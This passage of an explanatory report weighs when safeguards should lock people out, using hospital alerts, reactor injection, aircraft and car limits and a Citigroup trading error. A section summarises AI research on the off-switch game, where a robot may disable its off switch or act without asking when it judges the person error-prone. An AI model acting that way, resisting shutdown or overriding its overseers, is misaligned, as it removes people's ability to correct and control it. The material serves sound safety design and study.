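The alerts in the blocked group involved 52 patients, so about 1 in 13 had a delay or omission serious enough to worry the board. A phone call to the pharmacy takes minutes, yet the affected patients waited for days. A block can cause a much longer delay than its designer intended, because a busy person moves on to other work and may not return to the blocked task.

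The trial does not show whether the block did more good than harm. The researchers counted orders and delays, but did not establish how many bleeds the block prevented.

### Later reviews of hard stops

Later studies mostly found that blocking an order changes behaviour more than a warning does. AHRQ describes two randomised trials of alerts about drugs that are dangerous with warfarin. One trial, which only warned clinicians, had no clear effect, and the other was the trial by Strom and colleagues. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* summarises a Yale review of 32 articles. The review found four studies that compared hard stops directly with warnings that users could dismiss, and hard stops did better in three. None of the four compared how often patients came to harm.

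People also find ways around hard stops. In the Yale review, three of the ten studies that asked how users felt about hard stops found poor acceptance. Staff at one hospital avoided a form because it contained a hard stop, and staff at another seemed to enter false values to avoid triggering one. A designer who counts only blocked orders would record the false entries as successes. *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds* (Institute for Safe Medication Practices, 2023) recommends including doctors and pharmacists in decisions about hard stops to make such workarounds less likely.

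The evidence on prescribing alerts in general is larger but weaker. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) found that alerts improved prescribing in 58 of 69 studies. Most of the studies did not meet the reviewers' quality criteria, and only about one in six reported what happened to patients. Alerts improved prescribing less often in randomised trials (8 of 13, or 62 percent) than in other studies (50 of 56, or 89 percent). Without a control group, researchers can mistake an improvement that would have happened anyway for an effect of the alert.

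### What incident records leave out

Designers usually have no trial data, so they use incident records. These records leave out most of the times a lock or an override worked.

Incident reports can miss both cases where a safeguard was right and cases where it was wrong. If an operator presses a stop switch that the safeguard has locked, and sees two minutes later that the safeguard was right, no one has a reason to file a report. If someone cancels a spurious actuation, work carries on, and there may be no report of that either. In *Ethical, Medicolegal, and Organisational Pressures Shape Patient Safety at Hospital Interfaces*, an interview study of hospital staff in Romania, nurses and laboratory workers described stopping a task when a label or a dose looked wrong. The errors they caught this way "never entered the incident system".

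Missing records can make one option look much worse than it is. Suppose that over ten years people override a safeguard 200 times. They are right 190 times and wrong 10 times, and one of the wrong overrides leads to an accident. An analyst who searches only the accident reports will find only that harmful override. Similarly, a lock that prevents 50 wrongful cancellations and delays one rescue may appear in the reports only for the delay.

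A successful rescue can even hide the fault that made it necessary. After the breakers first failed at Salem, on 22 February, investigators concentrated on the manual trip and other problems that day and missed the failure of the automatic trip. They discovered it only after the breakers failed again three days later. The day before the Lion Air accident, a different crew saved the same aircraft but did not write in its log that they had used the cutout switches, so neither the mechanics nor the next crew knew that anyone had needed them.

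A company running AI agents should log, from the start, every suspension, every override and every attempt to lift a suspension while the lock is on. Someone should later judge whether each suspension was justified, preferably without knowing how the engineer responded. Attempts to lift a locked suspension are especially useful because they show which suspensions people would have cancelled if they could. Comparing these attempts with the later judgements shows how often those people would have been right.

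## Comparing the two risks to decide whether to lock, and for how long

A designer now has estimates of how often people cancel a safeguard that is right and how often the safeguard is wrong. One error may do far more damage than the other, so the designer has to multiply the frequency of each error by the loss it causes and compare the results.

### The decision rule

The comparison needs five quantities, all for the same window, which is the period the lock would cover:

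- *p* is the chance that an actuation is justified.
- *c* is the chance that a person who is free to cancel a justified actuation wrongly does so.
- *r* is the chance that a person who is free to cancel an unjustified actuation rightly does so.
- *H* is the loss from a wrong cancellation.
- *S* is the loss from leaving a wrong actuation in force for the whole window.

*H* and *S* can be in money, injuries or anything else, as long as both use the same unit.

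Without a lock, people may cancel a justified actuation, which costs *p* × *c* × *H* on average. They may also leave an unjustified one running, which costs (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*) × *S*. With a lock, nobody can cancel a justified actuation, but every unjustified one runs for the whole window, at an average cost of (1 − *p*) × *S*. The lock is therefore the better choice when:

*p* × *c* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *r* × *S*

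The left side is the harm the lock prevents, and the right side is the value of the help it blocks. The right side includes *r* because a lock blocks no help if people would have left the false alarm running anyway.

Suppose 9 out of 10 of a safeguard's actuations are justified. People would wrongly cancel 5 percent of the justified actuations and rightly cancel 60 percent of the unjustified ones. A wrong cancellation does 100 units of harm, and a false alarm left running does 2. Per actuation, allowing cancellation would cause an expected 0.9 × 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 units of harm and prevent 0.1 × 0.6 × 2 = 0.12, so the designer should lock. A safeguard that stops a machine in a safe state might have figures like these.

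Now suppose the safeguard is right only half the time, and letting a false alarm run does as much harm (100) as a wrong cancellation. The left side is 0.5 × 0.05 × 100 = 2.5 and the right side is 0.5 × 0.6 × 100 = 30, so the designer should leave the override in place. Pilots whose aircraft has started an automatic dive are in roughly this position.

With the losses in the first example, a lock would be worthwhile even if only 20 percent of actuations were justified, whereas with the losses in the second, more than 92 percent would have to be justified.

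A high rate of false alarms doesn't rule out a lock. At a reactor where 19 out of 20 emergency injections are unneeded, the crew might wrongly stop 10 percent of the needed ones and rightly stop 90 percent of the unneeded ones. A lock is then worthwhile if stopping a needed injection does more than 171 times as much harm as letting an unneeded one run until the lock ends. A melted core is far more than 171 times as harmful as a few hours spent removing boron from the water, provided the lock ends before the injection itself starts to damage the plant.

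### When the lock should end

The inputs change over time. As people work out what is happening, they usually become less likely to cancel a justified actuation, so *c* falls, and better at recognising a false alarm, so *r* rises. *S* often rises too, because a company can manage without its ordering system more easily for the first ten minutes than for the fourth ten minutes.

A designer can allow for this by dividing the time into short blocks and applying the rule to each. In this invented example, *p* is 0.9 and *H* is 100 in every block, and *S* is the loss from a wrong actuation during that block alone.

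| Minutes | *c* | *r* | *S* | Harm prevented | Help blocked | Lock? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 2 | 4.5 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 10–20 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 10 | 1.8 | 0.4 | Yes |
| 20–30 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 30 | 0.9 | 1.8 | No |
| 30–40 | 0.005 | 0.7 | 60 | 0.45 | 4.2 | No |

The inequality reverses at minute 20, so the lock should end then. If only half of the actuations were justified, the lock should end at minute 10. If only 1 in 20 were justified, there should be no lock.

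This calculation assumes that a mistake prevented in one block never happens later. At Three Mile Island, for example, a 20-minute timer would probably only have postponed the mistake. The designer should therefore count in *c* only the mistakes that waiting prevents. If 5 percent of people would wrongly cancel at once and 4 percent would still do so when the lock opens, the lock stops 1 percent of people from wrongly cancelling, and *c* should be 0.01.

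If waiting changes nobody's mind, a timer is worthwhile only when a late cancellation does less harm than an early one. That is partly true of a reactor, because its fuel gives off less heat over time.

### Uncertain estimates and catastrophic losses

None of the five inputs is likely to be accurate, so the designer needs to know how wrong they could be before the decision changes. It helps to rewrite the rule as three ratios multiplied together:

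*p* / (1 − *p*) × *c* / *r* × *H* / *S* > 1

In the first example the product is 37.5, and in the second it is one twelfth. Suppose each ratio could be wrong by a factor of 3. If all three errors went the same way, the product would be wrong by a factor of 27. An error that large would not change the first decision, because 37.5 / 27 is still more than 1, but it could reverse the second, because 27 / 12 is also more than 1. The designer in the second example should improve the weakest of the three estimates before relying on the answer.

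A factor of 3 may be optimistic. The two published estimates of human error 30 minutes into a reactor accident, from WASH-1400 and the THERP handbook, differ by a factor of 100. An error that large in *c* alone could reverse even the first decision.

Catastrophic losses make the problem worse, because the answer depends on probabilities too small to measure. Suppose a wrong cancellation causes a loss of 1,000,000, *p* is 0.9, *r* is 0.6 and *S* is 100, so that the right side is 6. If people wrongly cancel 1 justified actuation in 10,000, the left side is 90 and the designer should lock. If they cancel 1 in 1,000,000, the left side is 0.9 and the designer shouldn't. Distinguishing these two rates would take tens of thousands of tests.

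One alternative is to ignore the probabilities and compare the worst outcomes. In the first example, the worst outcome is a loss of 100 with an override and 2 with a lock, which favours the lock. When both errors could be catastrophic, this comparison doesn't help either. It is then better to change the safeguard so that one of the errors is no longer catastrophic. For example, if an aircraft's safeguard can lower the nose only slightly, a false actuation is much less likely to cause a crash.

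### Choosing between a person and a machine

Engineers have compared human and machine errors in this way for decades. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a test for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The designer estimates how often each would miss a failure or raise a false alarm, how likely a failure is, and the harm from wrong decisions and benefit from right ones.

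Suppose 1 check in 100 involves a real failure, a miss causes a loss of 100, and a false alarm causes a loss of 1. A person misses 10 percent of failures and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of safe cases, while a machine misses 1 percent of failures and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of safe cases. The average loss per check is about 0.11 for the person and 0.06 for the machine, so the machine should do the job. If a false alarm caused a loss of 5 instead, the averages would be about 0.15 for the person and 0.26 for the machine, so the person should do it.

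The test treats the person and the machine as alternatives, but when a designer is considering a lock, the machine has already acted and the person knows it. People's error rates can also change when they work with a machine. *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* (Inagaki, 2005) describes an experiment in which 20 students used a cruise control that warned them when the car ahead braked too hard for the system to handle. After seven trials with correct warnings, the system gave no warning on the eighth, and the students braked significantly late. A designer who measures people working alone may therefore get the wrong value for *c* or *r*.

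### Locking a driver's steering

In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) analysed how a car's computer could respond when a driver starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up from behind. The computer can give a warning, make the steering wheel stiffer so that the driver has to push harder, or lock the driver out by ignoring the steering for a while. They called the stiffer wheel soft protection and the lockout hard protection.

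Hard protection works if the computer detects the lane change and recognises the danger. Suppose it detects 95 percent of dangerous lane changes and recognises the danger in 90 percent of those (all percentages here are invented). It then prevents 85.5 percent of the accidents. Soft protection also needs the driver to give way, so if 80 percent of drivers do, it prevents only 68.4 percent. False alarms are equally frequent with all three responses, but a false warning annoys the driver, soft protection makes the driver push harder, and hard protection stops a safe lane change.

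Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that hard protection always prevents the most accidents, but they didn't count the harm from the lane changes it wrongly blocks, so their result doesn't show that it is the best choice. In the decision rule's terms, they included *c* but not *S*. On an empty motorway *S* is close to zero, but it could be very large if the driver was steering around a child. Their formulas also assume that the computer's two judgements fail independently, but a dirty camera might affect both.

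Inagaki and other colleagues had tested these responses in a driving simulator. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking, but they did not fully accept hard protection against lane changes, even though the computer never made a mistake in the tests. Inagaki and Sheridan suggested that people accept a machine doing something they failed to do, but may object when it stops them from doing what they want. The decision rule does not account for this reluctance. If drivers turn the whole system off because they dislike the lock, it will prevent no accidents.

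### Who should decide during a take-off

Inagaki had earlier proved that neither the pilot nor the machine should always have the final decision when an engine appears to fail as an aircraft accelerates along the runway. Pilots calculate a decision speed, V1, before each take-off. Below V1, they should stop. From V1 onwards, there may not be enough runway left to stop, so they should take off and then make an emergency landing. According to *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003), they have only one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide and begin to stop.

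Inagaki compared the expected losses when a pilot decides and when an automatic system decides, after an alert has sounded. In his model, the alert may be false, and the pilot may judge it correctly, misjudge it or hesitate. A wrong or late decision can lead to an emergency landing, an unnecessary stop or an aircraft running off the end of the runway.

| When the alert sounds | Who should decide |
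|---|---|
| Far below V1 | The pilot |
| Near V1, but a pilot who doesn't hesitate can still start to stop in time | Depends on the probabilities and losses |
| So near V1 that only the automatic system can start to stop in time | Depends on the probabilities and losses |
| So near V1 that neither can start to stop in time | The automatic system |

Far below V1, a pilot has time to recognise a false alarm, and stopping slightly late does little harm. Close to V1, the aircraft should take off whether or not the alert is true, so recognising a false alarm no longer helps, and hesitating might lead to a late stop.

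Control therefore passes from the person to the machine as the aircraft speeds up. When a lock prevents people from cancelling a safeguard, control passes from the machine to the person, because people have time to understand the situation while the system waits in a safe state.

Better information can partly replace a lock. Inagaki proved that the machine's advantage in the last case disappears if the display shows "Go" or "Abort" instead of "Engine failure", because the pilot no longer has to work out what the alert means at that speed. But in a flight simulator, Inagaki and his colleagues found that some aircraft still ran off the runway when pilots had the new display and full control, while none did when the computer could take over.

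The model is also limited because V1 takes into account whether the aircraft can fly with one failed engine, but not with two. If birds have damaged two engines, taking off could be fatal, and a machine that prevented the pilots from stopping would remove their best chance of survival. Inagaki notes that bird strikes, fires and burst tyres can produce symptoms similar to those of an engine failure.

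The best division of control also depends on what the designer measures. Inagaki and two colleagues simulated the response to a burst steam generator tube in a reactor. The response took the least time when the automation gave operators a short period to veto an action before carrying it out, but the operators' mental workload was best when the automation acted first and told them afterwards.

### The off-switch game

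The AI paper *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a similar choice, in which a machine decides whether to let a person stop it. It models a robot that aims to serve a person but doesn't know exactly what the person wants. The robot can act at once and disable its off switch, tell the person its plan and wait for a decision, or switch itself off.

Suppose the robot estimates an 80 percent chance that an action is worth 10 to the person and a 20 percent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 on average. If the person always decides correctly, waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, because the person stops the action if it is harmful and allows it otherwise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot in this game never loses by waiting for such a person, however confident it is.

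The result changes if the person makes mistakes. If they decide wrongly in a share *e* of cases, waiting is worth 8 − 10*e*. When *e* reaches 20 percent, waiting is no better than acting at once, and above that the robot does better by disabling the switch. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

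The decision rule for a lock gives the same answer. With *p* at 0.8, *c* equal to *e*, *r* equal to 1 − *e*, and both losses at 10, its two sides are equal when *e* is 0.2. The algebra is identical because disabling the switch locks people out. But here the robot makes the choice itself, using its own estimate of *p*.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derived a general formula. If the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the advantage of waiting over its next best option is:

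*Δ* = *σ*² × *E*[*π*′] − |*μ*| × Pr(*C*)

Here *E*[*π*′] measures how strongly the person's decisions respond to the action's true value, and Pr(*C*) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is most useful when the robot is very uncertain and the person judges well, and least useful when the robot expects a large benefit or loss and the person often overrules it for poor reasons.

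The model's weakest assumption is that people rarely make mistakes when the stakes are high. It sets the chance that a person allows an action worth *U* at 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*U*/*β*)), where *e* here is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and a larger *β* means a less rational person. With *β* at 1, the person wrongly stops an action worth 1 about 27 percent of the time, but one worth 10 less than once in 20,000 times. The crew at Three Mile Island made their mistake when the stakes were very high, because the evidence misled them. A designer who used this formula to estimate *c* could badly underestimate it for the worst accidents.

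The game also has only one round, and the robot learns about the person's wishes only from whether the person presses the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself. A designer can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, either. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains that a robot that is too uncertain will defer to the person so often that it is of little use.

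### Replies to the off-switch game

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot that receives a series of orders and learns from them what the person wants. They proved that always obeying is the best policy only if the person always gives the best order. The less rational the person is, the more the robot eventually gains by sometimes disobeying, but the more slowly it learns what the person wants.

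This result depends on the robot having a good model of what people care about. In simulations where the model left out some of what mattered, the robot could do worse than one that simply obeyed. The lockout on the Airbus at Warsaw similarly failed to account for something that mattered.

Milli and colleagues proposed a check for such gaps. The robot obeys the first few orders (ten in their simulation) and calculates how often it would have obeyed by its own judgement. If it would not almost always have obeyed, its model probably lacks something, and it should keep obeying. They advised designers to err towards obedience for now. A company could test a safeguard similarly by leaving it unlocked at first. If experienced staff often cancel it, and are right for reasons that the safeguard doesn't measure, the company should improve the safeguard before locking it.

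Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objected that a robot with a faulty goal may have no reason to obey a shutdown command. In his example, a risky action is equally likely to gain 2 or lose 50, and a safe one always gains 1. The robot has a 10 percent chance of containing a programming error that makes the loss look like a gain. With the error, it takes the risky action whatever the person orders. This creates a 5 percent chance of losing 50, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the maximum possible gain of 2.

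The result improves if the programmers make the robot obey the shutdown command without calculating whether to do so. The person can then order the safe action and shut down the robot if it disobeys. This strategy gains 1 when the robot works and 0 when it is faulty, which averages 0.9. The fix fails if the robot can avoid the situation in which the command works. Carey therefore argued for systems whose shutdown depends only on one small, verified component being correct. He thought the check by Milli and colleagues was not enough, because a system that guards against some kinds of error can still ignore commands when it has other kinds.

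If a safeguard estimates *p* itself when deciding whether to lock, a fault that makes it act wrongly may also make it overestimate the chance that it is right. The designer should estimate *p* from cases that people have checked independently.

These models assume that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes this assumption. In its example, an AI assistant has code to delete some files. The user knows which of two operating systems the computer runs, and the assistant knows which one the code works on. All four combinations are equally likely.

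| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to allow the code only on the new system, which gives an average of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. So the assistant does better by sometimes acting without asking, even though the user is perfectly rational.

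Garber and colleagues also proved that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can make every decision without any loss. Deciding whether to lock therefore requires asking who has information that the other lacks. A monitor may have read thousands of log entries that an engineer hasn't seen, while the engineer may know that the agent's task changed that morning. Sharing the information could remove the need for a lock, but there may not be time. Sharing only some of it can also backfire, since in some versions of the game giving the person more information made the AI defer less. The model assumes that asking the person has no downside and that the person makes no mistakes with the information available. The second assumption is least likely to hold just after an alarm.

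A more recent reply, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), rejects adding everything into one total. It proves that no agent that maximises a single sum of rewards can meet a standard set of five conditions for accepting correction in every situation. It proposes giving safety separate scores, which the agent must satisfy before it considers the reward for its task, so that no task, however valuable, can justify disabling the off switch. Once someone has set the highest acceptable probability of a catastrophic loss, a designer could treat that loss similarly, by ruling out any design that exceeds the limit and using the decision rule only to choose among the rest.

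### The American regulator's calculation

The NRC tried a calculation of this kind in 1982, when it considered requiring reactors to automate more of the emergency actions that operators performed. In Item B-17, it assumed that automatic controls would fail about once in 10,000 demands, and that trained operators would fail once in 100 under the stress of the early response and once in 1,000 later.

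The NRC measured the benefit in man-rem, a unit of radiation dose added up over everyone exposed. It put the total risk from American reactors over their remaining lives at 280,000 man-rem and attributed 40 percent of this to operator error, split equally between the early and later stages of an accident. It assumed that new rules would automate half of the operators' early actions and a fifth of their later ones. This would avoid 2,800 man-rem in the early stage and 5,000 later, or 7,800 in total. The cost would be $72 million, or about $9,200 for each man-rem avoided, so the NRC gave the issue medium priority.

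The early figure looks too low. Operator error in the early stage accounted for 56,000 man-rem, so automating half of the operators' actions might avoid nearly 28,000. The NRC seems to have divided by ten again because operators performed only 10 percent of early actions, although the 56,000 already counted only operator error. The NRC warned that a more detailed analysis could change its result by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction.

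Better training and procedures led the NRC to close the issue in 2000 without new requirements. They also weaken the case for automation, because they make operators less likely to fail. If they had cut operators' failure rates by 90%, automation would have had roughly a tenth as much risk left to remove, and at the same total cost, each man-rem avoided would have cost about $92,000.

That reasoning doesn't settle whether to lock a safeguard. The NRC was considering whether machines should take over tasks that operators might fail to perform, and its failure rates did not measure how often operators deliberately cancel a working safeguard. The calculation also left out the harm caused by automatic controls that act when they shouldn't, so it had nothing equivalent to *S*.

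## Designing the lock and the conditions that release it

The decision rule shows whether a lock is worthwhile and roughly when it should end. Most of the difficulty in building a lock is in designing its release, because a lock that opens too early prevents little and one that fails to open can turn a false alarm into an accident.

### The Westinghouse reset circuit

Reactors built by Westinghouse have a short lockout on their emergency systems. The NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, a training text, describes how the circuit works:

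1. A danger signal, such as pressure below 1,807 psi in the reactor's circuit, switches on a relay. The relay stays on even if the signal disappears, so it acts as a memory. While it is on, it keeps sending the start command to the pumps, valves and emergency generators.
2. The same relay starts a timer, usually set to 60 seconds.
3. When the timer runs out, it closes one contact in the reset circuit. A second contact closes when the reactor trip breakers open.
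4. The reset button works only when both contacts are closed.

Until then, operators can't interrupt any of the emergency functions. According to the manual, "locking out" the operator is meant to prevent people from interrupting a valid actuation and to give the equipment time to get into position. Some systems need several seconds to line up, and an interruption halfway through could leave them misaligned.

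Sixty seconds suits the second purpose better than the first, because it gives a valve plenty of time to move. At Three Mile Island, which had a different make of reactor, Frederick cut the flow about two and a half minutes after the pumps started. A 60-second lock would have released about a minute and a half before that. Neither contact measures whether the core has enough water.

Pressing the reset button only removes the start command. The pumps keep running and the valves stay where they are until an operator changes them. Cancelling the safeguard therefore takes at least two deliberate steps, and someone who presses reset by mistake does no immediate harm.

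A reset can cause harm later, because it also blocks further automatic actuation. Suppose the crew decides that an injection is unneeded, resets after two minutes and stops the pumps. If a pipe breaks ten minutes later, the pumps won't start by themselves. Someone has to notice the leak and press the manual start button, which still works. Pressing it clears the block and begins a new 60-second lock. Otherwise the block lasts until someone closes the reactor trip breakers again. If a danger signal is present when the breakers close, the emergency systems start.

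A block of this kind prevents the original danger signal, which may still be on when the crew resets, from restarting the whole sequence at once. A designer could limit the block to the signal present at the reset, so that the circuit responds again once that signal has cleared and returned. If that isn't possible, the panel should at least show clearly that the automatic start is off.

Westinghouse's newer AP1000 works in much the same way. According to the *AP1000 Design Control Document*, operators can reset the general emergency signal only after a preset delay. The reset doesn't move any equipment, and it blocks the signal while the trip breakers are open. The command to lower the pressure in stages, which lets more water reach the core, has its own latch. Resetting the general signal doesn't cancel that command, so operators have to clear its latch separately. A single reset for everything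 would be simpler, but an operator trying to stop one function could cancel another.

### Release by time and release by state

The Westinghouse timer opens the lock after a minute whatever is happening in the core. The alternative is to open it when measurements show that the danger has passed. The NRC combined the two in April 1979, when it told Westinghouse plants when operators could stop high-pressure injection. NRC required one of two conditions:

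- Both low-pressure pumps had been delivering water for at least 20 minutes, fast enough to keep the plant stable.
- High-pressure injection had run for 20 minutes, and the water in all the main pipes was at least 50°F below its boiling point at the current pressure.

If the crew stopped the pumps and then lost the 50°F margin, they had to restart them. As an exception, operators were to stop injection if continuing it threatened the steel vessel that holds the core, because cold water at high pressure can crack hot steel. These rules were a procedure, but a designer could use the same conditions to release a lock.

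Water at 1,600 psi boils at about 605°F, so a 50°F margin would require it to be at 555°F or below. At Three Mile Island, a 20-minute timer alone would have released the pumps while the water was still at its boiling point. The temperature condition would have kept them on.

In October 1979, NRC staff met the three American makers of pressurized water reactors and representatives of the plants' owners. The NRC's *Summary of Meeting Held on October 12, 1979 to Discuss Responses* (1979) reports that everyone agreed the conditions for stopping injection did not need to include an arbitrary running time, such as 20 minutes. It gives no reason, but three simple cases suggest one.

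| What is happening | When the water regains its 50°F margin | What a 20-minute minimum adds |
|---|---|---|
| There is no leak | After 3 minutes | 17 minutes of unneeded cold water |
| The pumps overcome a small leak | After 12 minutes | 8 more minutes of injection |
| The pumps can't yet keep up with a leak | Not within 20 minutes | Nothing, because the margin already keeps the pumps on |

If the temperature condition is reliable, the timer either delays a safe release or has no effect. It helps only if the reading may be wrong or short-lived. A designer can guard against a short-lived reading by requiring the margin to hold for a few minutes. The clock then starts when the plant reaches a good state instead of when the safeguard acts. Dunn's rule did this for the low-pressure pumps, which had to sustain sufficient flow for 10 minutes. A plain timer makes most sense when nothing measurable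 shows that the danger is over.

The people at the meeting wanted the simplest conditions that would satisfy every safety concern. The conditions had to be easy for operators to monitor, protect the vessel, and never mislead operators about how much water the circuit held or how close it was to boiling. The meeting ended without agreement on a set that did all this.

*Criteria for Securing High Pressure Injection Flow Following Automatic Actuation*, an undated plant document, gives different conditions for stopping the pumps in three kinds of event. For a break in one pipe, more than 20 minutes of injection is enough. In another case, operators have to check five things, including the 50°F margin. Operators therefore have to identify the event before they know which conditions apply, and if they get it wrong, they could stop the pumps too early.

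The rule for the circulation pumps changed even faster. In April, the NRC told plants to keep some pumps running during injection, because stopping them had helped to uncover the core at Three Mile Island. Later calculations showed that, with some small leaks, running the pumps pushed more water out of the break, which made matters worse if the pumps stopped later. The NRC then told plants to stop all of them immediately. By October, the participants agreed that operators needed some time to find out whether there was a leak. A lock built on the April rule would have enforced the wrong action within months. New rules should go into procedures first, where people can correct them quickly.

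The release of some safeguards now depends on the plant's state. The *U.S. EPR Final Safety Analysis Report* describes one that shuts off emergency water to a steam generator with a burst tube, so that the generator doesn't overfill and release radioactive water. Operators can reset the command only when the water level is back below the limit, and they must then open the valves separately. Another safeguard in the same reactor adds water when the level is too low. It resets itself when the level recovers, so that an automatic controller can hold the level steady. Normally, the design requires a person to do the reset unless the designers can justify an automatic one.

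### Release by people

Sometimes no instrument can show whether it is safe to release the lock. Someone then has to judge, and preferably the decision isn't left only to the person whose mistakes the lock is meant to prevent.

One option is to require two people to agree to release the lock. Under the THERP rule for high dependence, a second engineer who tends to trust the first only roughly halves the risk of a wrong release. The designer can make the second opinion more independent by having the second engineer examine the evidence and record a conclusion before seeing the first engineer's. It also helps if the two use different evidence, since two people reading the same faulty gauge will probably make the same mistake.

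Another option is to give the decision to someone elsewhere, such as a duty manager or an operator in a central control room. That person is under less pressure and may notice what the local crew has overlooked, but usually knows less about what is happening on site and may be hard to reach. The designer has to decide in advance what happens if nobody answers. The lock can stay on if the safe state lasts for days, but if it lasts only an hour, the local crew must be able to release it before the hour is up.

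Giving one person sole control of a lock is dangerous, as the Germanwings crash in the French Alps showed on 24 March 2015. After the attacks of September 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors that kept attackers out. Crew in the cabin could enter an emergency code if the pilots did not respond, but anyone in the cockpit could refuse entry and disable the keypad for several minutes, in case a hijacker had forced someone to reveal the code. The Germanwings co-pilot, alone in the cockpit, locked the captain out and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. A release from outside that he couldn't block might have saved them, but hijackers could also have used it. European regulators instead recommended that two authorised people be in the cockpit at all times, and later relaxed this recommendation.

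### Limits that give way

A designer who isn't confident enough to use a full lock can use a soft limit, which warns or resists but gives way if the person persists. Aircraft makers have disagreed for decades about which kind of limit to use. In normal operation, the computers on an Airbus A320 won't let the pilot bank more than 67 degrees or pull more than 2.5 times the force of gravity. On a Boeing 777, the control wheel pushes back when the bank passes about 35 degrees, but the pilot can override it by pushing harder.

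The hard limit lets a pilot who is about to hit a mountain pull the stick all the way back at once, without having to judge how close the aircraft is to a stall. Supporters of soft limits point to cases where pilots needed to exceed the design limits. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific. The recovery subjected the aircraft to about five times the force of gravity, roughly twice what it was designed for, and damaged the tail, but everyone survived. We don't know whether a gentler recovery would have worked, and a hard limit might have prevented the fall.

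Experiments with car steering give better evidence, because researchers can repeat the same danger with different systems. In one simulator test with cars in the driver's blind spot, stiffening the steering wheel prevented about as many collisions as a warning sound. A system that cancelled the driver's steering prevented more, and drivers accepted it as readily as the stiffer wheel. However, Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, notes that drivers sometimes prefer soft protection even when it may not prevent the error.

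The advantage of a hard limit depends on what the system can detect. Muslim and Itoh, in *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems*, tested this with drivers who were about to change lanes into danger:

| System | Crashes when the sensors could detect the dangers | Crashes when some dangers were undetectable |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 27 of 40 | Not tested |
| Stiffer wheel | 10 of 40 | 39 of 96 |
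| Steering lock | 0 of 40 | 43 of 96 |
| Lock in the blind spot, stiffer wheel elsewhere | 5 of 40 | Not tested |

The undetectable dangers included a car that approached too fast for the sensors to detect and a car ahead that braked suddenly after the driver had abandoned the lane change. When these dangers were counted, the lock did no better than the stiffer wheel. The difference between 43 and 39 crashes is small enough to be due to chance.

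The mixed system locked the steering only when the other car was in the driver's blind spot, and resisted less strongly when the driver could see the car. Drivers trusted it more than the full lock, though it prevented fewer crashes. Another group trained with the mixed system, and over three weekly sessions their crashes fell from 26 in 168 runs to none. They practised with the same kinds of danger throughout, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new kinds.

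### A partial lock with an emergency exit

The American F-16 fighter has a system that takes over and pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. Engineers had previously fitted six different warning systems, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. Warnings couldn't help a pilot who had passed out, and they often came so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off. The designers of the automatic system therefore had to keep it from taking over unnecessarily. The US Air Force's Air Combat Command ranks doing no harm as the system's first requirement, not interfering with the pilot as its second, and preventing collisions as its third.

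The engineers changed their minds after testing about how much the pilot should be able to override. Mark Skoog, who worked on the tests, said in remarks reproduced by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR that steering the wrong way for 0.3 seconds could make the aircraft lose hundreds more feet of altitude. A frightened pilot could easily do that by accident. The system now ignores the pilot's attempts to roll or turn the aircraft during the recovery. The pilot can still pull up harder, within limits, and can cancel the recovery by pressing a switch on the stick or pushing forward with 19 pounds of force.

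This arrangement blocks small movements that would weaken the recovery, but it lets the pilot strengthen the recovery and leaves one deliberate way to cancel it. It suits an aircraft better than a timed lock because the pilot may have only seconds to respond to a false actuation near the ground. According to the *Auto GCAS* page from Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's maker, the system needs no action from the pilot, so it also protects someone who is distracted or unconscious. The lock on rolling and turning matters mainly for the distracted pilot, who may grab the stick when the aircraft suddenly pulls up.

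### The warnings at Citigroup

Soft limits are much weaker when people can dismiss many of them with one click. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The trader typed that amount into the field for the number of units and created an order worth $444 billion.

The trading system used hard blocks, which an individual trader could not override, and soft blocks. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that the order produced 711 alerts, of which 65 were hard blocks. All the alerts appeared in one pop-up window that showed only the first 18 lines. The trader overrode all the soft blocks without having to read them.

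The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) traces what happened to the money:

| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Order as entered | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | $248 billion |
| Approved by the trader in a final window that showed the total | $196 billion |
| Stopped by further blocks before trading began | $7 billion |
| Suspended while the order was running | $163 billion |
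| Sold before the trader noticed and cancelled the rest | $1.4 billion |

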